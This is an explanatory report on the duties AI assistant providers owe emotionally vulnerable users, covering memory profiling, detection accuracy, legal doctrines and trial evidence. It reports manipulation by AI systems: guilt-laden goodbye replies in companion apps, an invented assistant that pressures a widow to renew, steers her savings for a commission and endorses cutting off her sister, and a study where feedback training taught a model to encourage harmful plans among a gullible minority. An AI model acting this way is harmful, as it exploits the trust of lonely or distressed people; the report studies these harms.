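# What an AI assistant owes a user it can tell is emotionally vulnerable

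## What is an emotionally vulnerable user, and what would a heightened duty add?

An AI assistant is a program that holds conversations in ordinary language. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are general-purpose assistants, while Replika and Character.AI are companion chatbots, designed or marketed to meet social or emotional needs. An assistant's provider is the company that controls its design, memory and commercial aims and that would bear any legal duty. An emotionally vulnerable user is someone whose distress, loneliness or low self-worth makes it harder to protect their own interests when dealing with the assistant. Some users disclose their vulnerability. When the system instead concludes it from what they write, how they behave and what it has stored about them, it is called inferred vulnerability.

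Every provider owes all its users a baseline duty, which includes describing the service honestly and taking reasonable care in building it. A heightened duty is what the provider also owes once it knows, or should know, that a particular user is vulnerable.

The question applies to general assistants as well as companion chatbots. In *AI Chatbots* (2026), Virginia's legislative commission on technology and science (JCOTS) saw no meaningful policy distinction between products sold as companions and general assistants that people use for company. Both run on the same kind of language model and share the design features that the commission associates with emotional harm.

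### How an assistant comes to hold a picture of a user

An assistant's information about a user comes first from the conversation. The system processes each new message together with the earlier part of the chat, so a remark made at nine o'clock about a husband's death can shape a reply at half past ten. If the provider stored nothing, this information would be lost when the chat closed.

The large providers now store some information about their users. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined ChatGPT's saved memory, a set of short notes that the system carries from one chat to the next. Eighty users obtained their records under European data protection law and donated them, and the researchers extracted 2,050 notes. For 96% of these, they found no request from the user to remember anything. About half the notes (52%) held psychological information. One recorded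 that the user had felt lonely at times and wanted more companionship. Another recorded that the user relied heavily on ChatGPT's advice because doctors were hard to reach and money was short.

Most of the notes in that 52% concerned wishes and goals. Only 14% of them contained an emotion, or about 7% of all notes. The researchers also used an AI model to judge how well the notes were supported. It rated 77% of notes as stated or paraphrased from the user's own words, 14% as logical inferences, and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. So a provider's file on a user can contain both stated and inferred vulnerability, with nothing to mark which is which.

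Those notes were at least separate lines that a user could read. OpenAI has since moved to a system called Dreaming. Tom's Guide reported in *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own* that it synthesises past conversations and updates the result automatically. OpenAI's help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, lists past chats, files and connected apps such as Gmail among the possible sources, and warns that the summary users can open may omit details. Selecting "Don't mention this again" reduces references to a subject but doesn't delete the underlying source. The system can therefore draw on more information about a person than that person can inspect.

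OpenAI keeps a different record for emergencies, which it described in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026). A model trained for safety reasoning writes short notes on earlier signs of serious risk. OpenAI stores these notes separately from ordinary memory and keeps them for a limited time. They currently cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others. They don't cover ordinary loneliness, so if the system records it at all, it will probably do so in the memory used to personalise the service.

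### How many people, and what the provider stands to gain

Estimates of how many people use chatbots this way vary a good deal, mostly because researchers define the use differently. In *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 and found that about half use chatbots and one in ten use them for emotional support, rising to one in five among adults under 30. A Pew Research Center chart from the same survey, *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*, shows that 4% use them for companionship.

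*The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, gives a much larger figure. It classes 27% of adult US internet users as "AI companion users", and 17% of those aged 50 to 64. Its definition covers anyone who had used a chatbot in the past six months for amusement, personal advice, role play or any of several other purposes, so it includes many people with no emotional stake. Of the companion users, 23% had turned to AI when lonely or depressed, which is roughly 6% of adult internet users and much closer to Pew's figures. In Britain, the Oxford Internet Institute's *UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI* (2026) found that 31% of regular users of these tools had used them for personal and emotional support, which included asking for help with decisions.

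Severe cases are far rarer. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users, or 1,500 per million, show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and that the same share have conversations with explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent. The two groups partly overlap. The company cautioned that such rare events are hard to measure and that its estimates may change significantly.

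Emotional use also extends to decisions about money and family. In the Elon survey, 41% of companion users had explored major financial questions with AI and 31% major family issues. Some 39% had told it things they would not tell other people, and 24% would miss it a lot if they could no longer talk to it about personal matters.

In *Socio-Digital Vulnerability*, DiPaola and Calo conclude that Replika's finances relied on emotional connection and long-term engagement. Around 2023, users could talk to their companion for free, but they paid for coins and gems that bought it new clothes and personality traits, or for a $60 yearly subscription that added voice calls and selfies. The company claimed that about a quarter of users subscribed.

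General assistants have a weaker version of the same incentive. Under a flat subscription, each extra hour of conversation uses computing power and brings in no extra revenue, but the customers who would miss the assistant most are the least likely to cancel. A provider that earns a commission when a user buys something, however, profits directly from that user's trust.

### Trait, state and relationship

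People use the word "vulnerable" in three senses, and a duty would work differently under each.

The oldest view treats vulnerability as a lasting trait or status. US children's online privacy law protects those under 13, and courts look more closely at late changes to an elderly person's will. Such rules are easy to apply because a birth date or a diagnosis shows who qualifies, but they miss vulnerable people outside the protected groups. DiPaola and Calo imagine a man with no disability who goes through a trauma, starts drinking and becomes attached to a Replika bot. He gets no special protection because he belongs to no protected group.

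His case shows vulnerability as a passing state. Bereavement, divorce or a run of sleepless nights can impair anyone's judgment, and most people recover. A duty based on such states would have to start and stop as the user's condition changed, and saved memory is poorly suited to that. A note saved during a bad week may still affect replies long afterward, and a user who was fine at sign-up may be vulnerable by the third month.

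In the third sense, a user is vulnerable because of their relationship with the assistant. The bioethicist Florencia Luna argued that vulnerability is "a layer and not a label", meaning that a change in a person's situation can add a layer or remove one. An assistant can be part of that situation. In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority, worried about minors, ordered Replika's maker, Luka, to stop processing Italian users' data. Luka responded by ending erotic conversation for everyone. Some adults who had formed romantic attachments to their Replikas were so distressed that the company posted information about suicide prevention. Whether or not these users were vulnerable before they signed up, they had become vulnerable to the company's product decisions. The family law scholar Clare Huntington argues more generally that users become vulnerable through their attachments to AI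 companions, in an article that The Regulatory Review summarised in *Regulating AI Companions*.

This third sense is the strongest basis for a heavier duty. A provider can fairly object that it did not cause a user's grief and is not licensed to diagnose it. Its objection is weaker when its product fostered a dependence that its logs record. The senses overlap in practice, though, and a person who arrives in a bad state probably becomes attached more quickly.

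### The case of Ruth

An invented case illustrates the differences. Ruth is 61 and widowed. She has talked to an assistant every night for four months, and its saved memory contains a note that she is lonely and feels she is a burden to others. Three things then happen.

- **A. The renewal.** Ruth tries to cancel. The assistant replies that it will miss her, and she buys a $240 annual plan instead.
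- **B. The investment.** The assistant steers $30,000 of her savings into a financial product. The seller pays the provider a $600 commission.
- **C. The sister.** Ruth writes that her sister would be better off without her calls. The assistant agrees. Ruth stops calling, and her depression deepens.

Ruth has all three kinds of vulnerability to some degree. Her low self-worth may be a long-standing trait, her grief is a state that may pass, and four months of nightly talk have created a relationship. The provider collects $240 from the renewal and $600 from the investment, but it earns nothing directly from the rift with her sister, which harms Ruth most.

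### Negligence, consumer law and equity

Lawyers would rely on different legal grounds in the three incidents. To succeed in negligence, Ruth would have to show that the provider owed her a duty of care, fell below the standard of a reasonable company, and so caused damage of a kind that courts compensate. Courts compensate physical injury more readily than purely financial loss or distress that falls short of a recognised illness. Negligence fits the sister incident best, provided Ruth can prove that the assistant's reply made her depression worse, and it hardly fits the renewal.

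Negligence law can already require more care towards someone with a known weakness. In *Paris v Stepney Borough Council* (1951), an employer knew that a garage hand had only one good eye. Britain's highest court held that the employer had to weigh the graver consequences of an eye injury for him, even if it did not need to give goggles to his two-eyed colleagues. The ruling entitled him to more care, but a careful defendant remains free to pursue its own interests.

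Consumer law consists mainly of statutes against misleading or unfair trading, which a regulator can often enforce without waiting for a customer to sue. A practice is usually judged by its effect on a typical consumer. Under the European Union's directive on unfair commercial practices, it is judged by its effect on the average member of a clearly identifiable group if infirmity, age or credulity makes that group vulnerable and the trader could foresee that the practice would distort its members' choices. This test fits a sales script aimed at thousands of people more naturally than a message composed for Ruth alone from a note about her.

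Equity is the branch of judge-made law that began in the English Court of Chancery and restrains the abuse of trust and power. A judge applying it looks at the relationship between two parties and how one of them gained a benefit. Its main doctrines here are undue influence, unconscionable dealing and fiduciary duty, and its remedies can include undoing a bargain or taking away a gain. If Ruth's $30,000 investment does well, she has no loss to claim in negligence, but if the provider owed her loyalty, a court could still make it give up the $600. Equity can do much less about the sister, because there is no bargain to undo and no obvious gain to take away.

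A heightened duty could therefore mean several things. The mildest version raises the standard of care, as it did for the garage hand. A stronger version would make the provider prove that Ruth decided freely, where normally she would have to prove that she did not. The strongest would bar the provider from profiting at her expense without her informed consent.

### Why dependence might create a duty, and why adults might prefer equal treatment

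The political philosopher Robert Goodin gave the best-known argument for duties of this kind in *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985). He argued that when one person's interests depend heavily on what another does, the second person has a special responsibility to protect those interests, and that the responsibility grows with the power to affect them. Special obligations, such as those to children or clients, are more commonly explained by a promise, a contract or a choice to take them on, but Goodin thought this explanation failed too often. Parents owe care to children they did not plan, and a lone passer-by should pull a drowning stranger out of the water without having promised anything. In Goodin's argument, a person is always vulnerable to someone in particular and in respect of something in particular. Ruth is vulnerable to this provider when it comes to whom she talks to at night, and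 hardly at all to her electricity company.

Taken alone, the argument proves too much. Plenty of people depend on a bus route or a favourite columnist, and it seems odd that a stranger could load someone with duties simply by leaning on them. Three further facts narrow it in Ruth's case:

- **Knowledge.** The provider's system holds the note about her loneliness and can use it in composing each reply.
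- **Power.** The provider sets the assistant's tone, memory and price, and can change any of them overnight, as Luka did. Ruth can only stay or leave.
- **Invited reliance.** A company that sells warmth and a long memory has asked for her trust. Someone who believes that all special duties must be voluntarily assumed could accept a duty on this ground.

Products differ in how much they invite users to rely on them. OpenAI has published a sample reply in which ChatGPT tells an attached user that it is there to add to the good things people give, not replace them. A provider whose assistant actually behaved that way would invite less reliance than one that sells romance. Some researchers inside the industry share the basic worry. In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024), mostly Google DeepMind researchers, argued that personalisation and natural language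 leave people open to inappropriate influence. They wrote that relationships with assistants should not rest on "unwarranted emotional entanglement or material dependence".

The opposing view is that a provider should treat competent adults alike. Ruth's grief does not make her incapable of choosing a subscription or an investment, and she might reasonably resent a company that withholds options from her because software has classified her as lonely. A duty triggered by knowledge could also push providers to probe everyone's state of mind more closely, or to avoid learning about it at all. They might also turn lonely people away. In the Elon survey, 77% of companion users said they often or sometimes feel better after talking to AI, while 16% said they feel worse. These self-reports are weak evidence about long-term effects, but they suggest that withdrawing the service would hurt some users.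 The Replika episode suggests the same, since a step taken to protect minors hurt adults whom the regulator had not had in mind.

Supporters of equal treatment also propose raising the baseline for everyone. If it is wrong for an assistant to plead with Ruth when she tries to cancel, it is probably wrong to plead with any customer, and a general ban would spare the provider from working out who is lonely. A rule that providers disclose every commission or take none would similarly solve much of the investment problem.

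A general rule works far less well in the case of the sister. Agreeing that a user should stop phoning a relative may be sensible when the relative is a bully, but harmful when the user sees herself as a burden and has few other people to talk to. No general rule can distinguish these cases, because the difference lies in the user. A heightened duty would add most here, but the provider would also depend most on having read the user correctly.

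## How well can an assistant tell that a user is vulnerable?

Current systems are good at recognising a crisis that the user states, but much worse at inferring loneliness or low self-worth from someone's messages as a whole. Researchers usually measure this with two rates. Sensitivity is the share of vulnerable people whom a detector flags, and specificity is the share of everyone else whom it doesn't flag. Both depend on a reference standard, which is the outside judgment that a study treats as correct. This may be a clinician's reading of the text, a questionnaire score, or the person's own view of how bad things were.

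### Explicit disclosure

Vulnerability is easiest to detect when a user says what is wrong. Nelson, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset*, tested a crisis filter from Verily, the health technology company that employs most of them. They used language models to write 1,800 messages, half of them crisis messages, and two clinicians labelled each one. The filter caught 99.0% of the crisis messages and correctly passed 99.2% of the rest. However, 91% of the crisis messages stated the risk outright, as in "I want to kill myself". On 794 messages from a separate NVIDIA dataset, the filter caught 98.2% of the crisis messages but correctly passed only 85.9% of the rest.

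A detector's score depends heavily on whose test set is used. OpenAI's general moderation filter, which screens for many kinds of harmful content, caught 41.9% of Verily's crisis messages and 88.2% of those in the NVIDIA set.

Real conversations give better evidence. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) audited 20,000 chats with Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, where most of the team work. Clinicians read 600 randomly chosen chats without seeing an AI judge's verdicts on them, and found suicidal or self-harm content in six. The AI judge had flagged all six, along with 5 of the other 594. Its sensitivity was therefore 100% in this sample, but with only six cases the true figure could be as low as 54%.

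A separate safety classifier inside the product did worse. Across the 20,000 chats, clinicians confirmed 80 in which it had missed suicidal or self-harm content, although Ash itself offered crisis resources in 77 of them. One user had made up a code in which shapes stood for things like self-harm scars and colours showed how close the user was to acting. When the user later wrote only in the code, the classifier didn't flag the messages.

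People in crisis often speak indirectly, and suicide risk is harder for models to judge than some other dangers. In *Large language models for psychosocial risk assessment*, Vowels, Vohra and colleagues (2026) turned survey answers from 180 people into short case descriptions of past suicidality, partner violence or substance misuse. They compared the models' assessments with each person's own rating of the risk. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet, both now old models, identified the type of risk accurately but had more trouble with suicidality than with the other two.

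Risk that emerges over a conversation is also harder to handle. In December 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages involving clear risk, but in only 86% of longer test conversations. These figures measure how appropriate the replies were, so they are only indirect evidence of how well the model detects risk.

### Wording

Without a disclosure, a system has to work from how someone writes. Thomas, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model performance versus human expert ratings*, gave the open model Mixtral 100 transcripts from krisenchat, a German crisis line for young people. Four counsellors from its suicide prevention unit rated the same transcripts. With a few worked examples in its instructions, the model identified 31% of the very-high-risk cases, with a specificity of 92%. It was good at detecting concrete signs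 such as hearing voices, but did little better than chance on social withdrawal, even though the counsellors agreed closely. Mixtral dates from 2023, and a current model would probably do better overall. The pattern is still plausible, because someone who hears voices may well mention it, while someone who has withdrawn from friends may just write about them less.

People seem to reveal the most when they write about themselves. *Large Language Models and Text Embeddings for Detecting Depression and Suicide* (Lho, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested models on sentences that 1,064 Korean psychiatric patients had completed as part of a psychological test, and compared the results with depression and suicide questionnaires. Performance was measured by AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen affected person above a randomly chosen unaffected one, so guessing scores 0.5. GPT-4o scored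 0.72 for depression and 0.73 for suicide risk on the patients' sentences about themselves, and lower on sentences about family or relationships. The best classifier trained on the patients' answers reached 0.84 for depression but only 0.74 for suicide risk. Low self-worth may therefore show up in text when someone asks about it directly, but few users will complete 50 such sentences for an assistant.

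Sehgal, Folk and colleagues (2026), in *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories*, used the evidence closest to what an ordinary assistant sees. They collected the ChatGPT histories of 766 people in the US, UK and Canada, who also filled in the PHQ-8, an eight-question measure of depressive symptoms over the past two weeks. The 195 people who scored at or above the threshold for moderate symptoms used words like "I" and "me" more often than the rest (31 per thousand words, against 25). A larger share of their conversations concerned loneliness (2.2% against 0.8%), and a larger share contained sustained self-blame or feelings of worthlessness (2.0% against 0.7%).

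These are differences between averages, and the two groups overlap heavily. The best classifier had an AUROC of 0.59. It found 49% of the people with higher scores, and 34% of the people it flagged were in that group, compared with 25% if people had been picked at random. Those figures imply a specificity of about 68%. The researchers concluded that the signal was too weak for screening. Their classifier only counted categories of words, so a strong model reading whole conversations might do better, but that would need to be tested.

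Lasting traits seem even harder to detect. Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025), in *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, asked three models to estimate personality from interviews in which 555 US adults talked about recent emotional and social experiences. The best correlation with a personality questionnaire was 0.27, which accounts for about 7% of the variation between people. One model gave much the same answers when run repeatedly, so a provider can't assume a detector is accurate because it is consistent. Researchers seem to have done little work on inferring self-esteem itself, which differs from personality but is also a stable trait that people seldom state.

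Test designers have concentrated on crisis. *TrustMH-Bench* (2026) includes a test that sorts messages into six kinds of crisis, from suicidal ideation to substance withdrawal, none of which is loneliness. Products may also concentrate on crisis. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI with teenage accounts. It acknowledged the companies' work on suicide prevention but found systematic failures across conditions including anxiety and depression.

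### Time, memory and voice

The time of day someone writes is a weak clue. In the study by Sehgal and colleagues, people with higher depression scores had 14.2% of their conversations between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m., compared with 9.7% for the others. Insomnia, loneliness, shift work or caring for a relative could explain the gap. Length of use was less informative, since the higher-scoring group did not simply have longer conversations.

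Memory lets a system detect repetition across messages that might each look ordinary. A user who mentions an empty weekend every week for four months reveals much more than one who mentions it once. Among people who had used ChatGPT for at least six months, those with higher scores had more months in which loneliness came up unusually often.

Stored information can also be wrong, as some of ChatGPT's saved notes were. OpenAI keeps separate safety notes on serious risks, and in its own evaluations these scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy.

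A crisis detector might find nothing in Ruth's chats, because she has never mentioned suicide. But her saved note records that she feels like a burden, which psychologists treat as a warning sign for suicide. A crisis and low self-worth are therefore not always easy to tell apart.

Research on loneliness often uses data other than chats. *Behavioral Indicators of Loneliness* (2025) had language models answer eight loneliness questions on students' behalf from records of the students' smartphone activity. *Predictors of Loneliness in Older Adults Using Multimodal Analysis of Speech* (2026) combined the sound of older people's voices with their choice of words to predict emotional loneliness. An assistant with a voice mode receives both the user's voice and their words, but good results on research recordings would not show that it can recognise loneliness in everyday calls.

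### Languages and groups

Error rates probably differ between groups, though it is hard to say by how much. Verily's messages were all in English. The krisenchat study included only female users, and three-quarters of the Korean patients had clinically significant depression. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) cites a Portuguese model that detects suicidal ideation well, but lists cultural bias among the remaining problems. Separate studies like these can't show how one detector's errors vary by language.

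A detector's accuracy probably varies across languages and groups of users. Korean speakers often leave out "I", so a detector that counts first-person pronouns in English would not work in Korean. Young people use slang such as "unalive" for suicide, and the terms keep changing, which makes them hard to detect. A detector that relies on late-night use would wrongly flag nurses on night shifts and new parents. If an assistant owed users extra care only after a flag, people whose vulnerability the detector tends to miss would get less protection.

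### What providers report

OpenAI has published the most detailed estimates. Besides its 0.15% rates for suicidal planning and for emotional attachment, it estimated in October 2025 that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The technology newsletter Platformer put this at 560,000 of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users. By February 2026 that total had passed 900 million, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). At the same rates, about 630,000 people a week would show possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.35 million would show signs of suicidal planning. OpenAI's May 2026 post on its safety notes gave no new rates.

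These estimates come from a detector. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that it has to tolerate some false positives to catch a useful share of rare cases, but it did not give the detector's sensitivity or specificity. Anthropic also left out these figures when it described the classifier that scans Claude.ai conversations for suicide and self-harm. That classifier also flags fictional scenarios, so a novelist may see the same helpline banner as someone in danger. Neither company estimated in its post how many users are lonely.

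Outsiders have little information with which to check these systems. Partnership on AI (2026), a nonprofit that works with AI companies, noted that chatbots detect and evaluate risk in different and often opaque ways. OpenAI promises to alert parents when a linked teenage account shows signs of self-harm, but Common Sense Media pointed out that nobody outside the company knows how often it fails to send an alert. Chakarian's *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (2026), published in the Los Angeles Times in October, covered a report that the alerts had failed.

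### Why most crisis flags are wrong

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when it looks for something rare. Suppose that 0.15% of a million users are in crisis, which is 1,500 people. A detector with 90% sensitivity finds 1,350 of them and misses 150. If its specificity is 99%, it also flags 1% of the other 998,500 users, or 9,985 people. Only 1,350 of its 11,335 flags are right, about 12%. The general formula is:

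share of flags that are right = (prevalence × sensitivity) ÷ [(prevalence × sensitivity) + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)]

Loneliness is far more common, so a larger share of flags can be correct even when the detector is less accurate. The table assumes that 20% of users are lonely. It also shows the results when rates from two of the studies replace the assumed ones.

| Detector, applied to one million users | Prevalence | Sensitivity | Specificity | Correct flags | False flags | Share right |
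|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis, assumed accuracy | 0.15% | 90% | 99% | 1,350 | 9,985 | 12% |
| Crisis, accuracy of the Ash judge | 0.15% | 100% | 99.16% | 1,500 | 8,387 | 15% |
| Loneliness, assumed accuracy | 20% | 90% | 90% | 180,000 | 80,000 | 69% |
| Loneliness, accuracy of the ChatGPT depression classifier | 20% | 48.7% | 68% | 97,400 | 256,000 | 28% |

Among Ash's own users, about 1% of chats involved suicide or self-harm, and 6 of the judge's 11 flags were right. With the same accuracy on a general assistant, where such chats are rarer, 15% of flags would be right. Small changes in specificity matter just as much. Nelson and colleagues projected that 72% of their filter's flags would be right if 2% of messages were crises. With the lower specificity they measured on the NVIDIA messages, that figure drops to about 12%.

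A 12% hit rate is good enough for a gentle response. Showing a helpline number briefly irritates 9,985 people who don't need it, but it also reaches 1,350 people who may. The hit rate is too low to justify calling the police or a relative, since about seven in eight of those calls would be mistakes.

Human reviewers could sort the flags first, but at 900 million users these rates would produce about 9 million false flags. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group at OpenAI that already cannot keep up. Asking the user is a second check that takes less work, because a frank answer tells the assistant directly what it would otherwise have to infer.

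False flags also build up. If a detector wrongly flagged a random 1% of users each week, about 41% of people who were never in crisis would have at least one flag after a year. The real share would be lower, because the detector would repeatedly flag the same people, such as novelists and users who make dark jokes. Still, a provider that kept every flag would soon have many false ones on record.

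If 69% of the people flagged as lonely are lonely, the flag could support a somewhat firmer response, provided that it takes nothing away from the user. If the assistant stops pleading with flagged customers who try to cancel, the 80,000 people it has misjudged lose nothing. But if it refuses to discuss an investment with flagged customers, it restricts those 80,000 people and another 180,000 who are lonely but may be able to decide for themselves.

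The 69% figure also assumes a much better detector than the one Sehgal and colleagues tested. Their classifier was built to detect depression, so it is only a rough stand-in, but with the same accuracy a provider would miss 102,600 of the 200,000 lonely users. Those misses strengthen the case for giving everyone the mildest protections, such as a ban on pleading with customers who try to cancel.

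## How do assistants affect lonely or distressed users?

Ordinary conversation with an assistant over a few weeks seems to change most adults' mental health very little, but it does change how attached they feel to the assistant and whom they would rather confide in. Some chatbots designed for treatment have eased depression. Researchers have seldom tested directly whether lonely or distressed people fare worse than others with the same assistant, so the answer to that is much less clear.

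Surveys are a poor guide to how chatbots affect loneliness. If heavy users are lonelier, the chatbot may have made them lonely, or they may have turned to it because they were already lonely. A randomised trial avoids this problem by assigning people to different conditions by chance, so the groups should otherwise be alike.

Whether a chatbot counts as harmful also depends on what researchers compare it with. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) counts people as harmed if they end up worse off than they would have been without the companion, or with a more responsibly designed one. Most of the large trials compare one chatbot with another, so they can show which designs do better but not whether people would have been better off with no chatbot.

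### A month of daily conversation

In the best-known trial, researchers from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days (Fang, Liu et al., 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked.

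Across all groups, participants ended the month slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less with other people. Since everyone used a chatbot, holidays or the time of year could explain both changes. The differences between groups were small too. People assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who chose their own (a coefficient of 0.03 on a four-point scale) but slightly less dependent on the chatbot (0.06 on a five-point scale). Voice users were slightly less lonely and less dependent than text users when the researchers held daily use constant. However, the voice modes also led people to talk for longer, so holding use constant means the comparison is no longer purely randomised.

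The result that drew most attention was that people who spent more time with the chatbot each day finished the month lonelier, less sociable and more dependent on it. But the researchers didn't assign the amount of use, which ranged from about 1 to 28 minutes a day, so heavier use may not have caused these differences. They adjusted for how lonely each person was at the start, but not for events during the month. A breakup in the second week, for example, could make someone both lonelier and more talkative.

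In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 UK adults talk to versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 that varied in warmth, for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They made the model warmer by adding a pattern to its internal activity and colder by subtracting it. Warm versions joked, professed feelings and showed an interest in the user, while cold ones stayed formal.

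In the first session, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. But people became more attached over the month. They felt sadder when conversations with a warm version ended, and this sadness grew. Warm versions also slightly improved people's mood straight after a conversation, but made no measurable difference to their emotional or social health by the end of the study.

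The team classed 23% of participants as showing signs of dependence, meaning they came to want the assistant more while liking it less. The team estimated that one extra person showed this pattern for every 23 who received a warm version rather than a cold one, or for every 11 when the warm version also discussed emotional topics. These are trends in questionnaire answers, not clinical diagnoses, but they are evidence that design can cause attachment without any lasting benefit to the user.

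### Whom people would rather confide in

Many people who come to rely on an assistant emotionally may not have intended to. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* that this reliance usually begins in routine use. For example, someone asks for help with a tense email, mentions a quarrel, gets a kind reply and comes back with the next problem.

Their main evidence comes from the same 981-person trial, so it isn't independent support. Before and after the month, participants said whether they would rather discuss personal issues with a human or an AI. Among those assigned personal topics, preference for humans fell by 10.3% and preference for AI rose by 11.6%. Among those who chose their own topics, the changes were 5.4% and 9.5%. Preferences hardly changed among those assigned impersonal topics. Because participants were assigned to groups at random,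 this is good evidence that personal conversations caused the shift, though it doesn't show that anyone contacted friends less often.

In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind trial with similar findings, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a model about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version remembered earlier conversations, another drew on a long questionnaire about the user, and a third had no personal information. Participants who used the version with memory or the one with no personal information became less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice, but those who used the questionnaire version did not. The researchers suggest that an assistant working from a questionnaire seems more like a machine, and so less like a substitute for a friend.

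Users grew closer to the assistant over the five days in every group, but no faster when it remembered them. Kirk and colleagues also found mostly null effects from giving the model access to past chats over a month. Shi and colleagues want regulators to cap memory in emotional conversations because they think it speeds up attachment. These two trials give that proposal little support, but five days and four weeks are much shorter than Ruth's four months of nightly talk.

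### Trials in which chatbots helped

The clearest benefits come from chatbots built as treatment and tested on people who needed it. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz et al., 2025) tested Therabot, which a Dartmouth team had trained on therapy dialogues written for the purpose. The 210 participants were adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. About half used Therabot for four weeks while the rest stayed on a waiting list. Among those with depression, scores on a 27-point symptom questionnaire fell by 6.1 points with Therabot and by 2.6 points on the waiting list.

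That is a large effect for four weeks. Some of it may come from the comparison with people on a waiting list, who get no attention and have little reason to expect to feel better. Staff also monitored the conversations for safety, which no general assistant can offer every user.

Much simpler software has also helped. In a 2017 trial by Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Vierhile, 70 students received either Woebot, a scripted chatbot based on cognitive behavioural therapy, or an electronic book about depression. After two weeks, depressive symptoms had fallen more in the Woebot group.

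The evidence on loneliness is mostly about short-term relief. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his co-authors, found that talking to a companion chatbot eased loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching videos. It also found that loneliness fell over a week of daily conversations. Feeling heard seemed to explain much of the effect.

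These results are compatible with the null findings of Kirk and colleagues. A conversation can comfort someone briefly without making them less lonely a month later, and a general assistant isn't a course of treatment. Luettgau and colleagues (2025) similarly found no lasting benefit to well-being in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, although participants reported acting on the assistant's advice after 20-minute conversations. Still, the Therabot participants were unwell when they started and improved more than people on the waiting list, so providers that turned distressed users away could deny some of them help.

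### Emotional appeals at goodbye

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) also documented how companion apps can exploit the feelings they create. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* studied what happens when a user says goodbye. In chat records from three systems, between 11.5% and 23.2% of conversations included a farewell. The share was higher in longer conversations and passed half in some of the longest, so the most engaged users give an app the most chances to intervene as they leave.

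The researchers then tested six popular companion apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanging four messages with the chatbot before saying goodbye. Of 1,200 farewells, 43% drew an emotionally manipulative reply. Some replies appealed to the user's guilt about leaving ("You're leaving already?"), and others hinted at something the user would miss, such as a selfie.

The team tested whether this works on people in experiments with 3,300 US adults. Manipulative replies increased activity after the goodbye by up to 14 times, though probably from a low base, since most people who say goodbye stop writing. Curiosity and anger, rather than enjoyment, explained the extra activity. The manipulation can also hurt the company, since people in the last experiment who noticed it were more inclined to leave the app and speak badly of it.

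The assistant that told Ruth it would miss her when she tried to cancel used the same kind of appeal, though a $240 plan matters much more than a few extra minutes of chat. The experiments also don't show that she would be easier to persuade to stay than anyone else. The participants represented US adults in general, and the researchers tested whether the length of the conversation changed the effect, but not whether loneliness did. The study therefore supports a rule against using such appeals on any user.

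### How training on approval can produce flattery

An assistant can learn to flatter without anyone programming it to. Developers usually train a model partly on ratings of its replies, which may come from paid reviewers, other models or users who press thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Training then makes replies like the approved ones more likely. If people approve of agreement slightly more often than correction, the model will drift towards agreeing with them, even when they are wrong.

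The model can also end up treating users differently, because each reply depends on the text it receives, including anything the system has stored about the user. Suppose that 98% of users approve of a frank warning 80% of the time and of encouragement 20% of the time. The other 2% have the opposite tastes. A model that warns everyone earns approval 78.8% of the time:

(0.98 × 80%) + (0.02 × 20%) = 78.8%

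A model that warns 98% of users and encourages the other 2% earns approval 80% of the time. Training for approval favors this behavior whenever the text gives some clue about which group a user belongs to. The provider could easily miss the change, because average approval barely moves and 98% of users see no difference.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed that training a model on user feedback can lead it to manipulate users. The researchers repeatedly retrained Llama 3 8B, a small model that already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users talked to the model as they would to a therapist, and some wanted encouragement to do something harmful, such as returning to drugs. The researchers made a minority of users "gameable", meaning they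 would approve of harmful encouragement, and described them as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot.

Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model came to encourage their harmful plans while giving the other 98% sensible advice. This also happened when the text didn't describe the gameable users as gullible, so other clues were enough to trigger the behavior.

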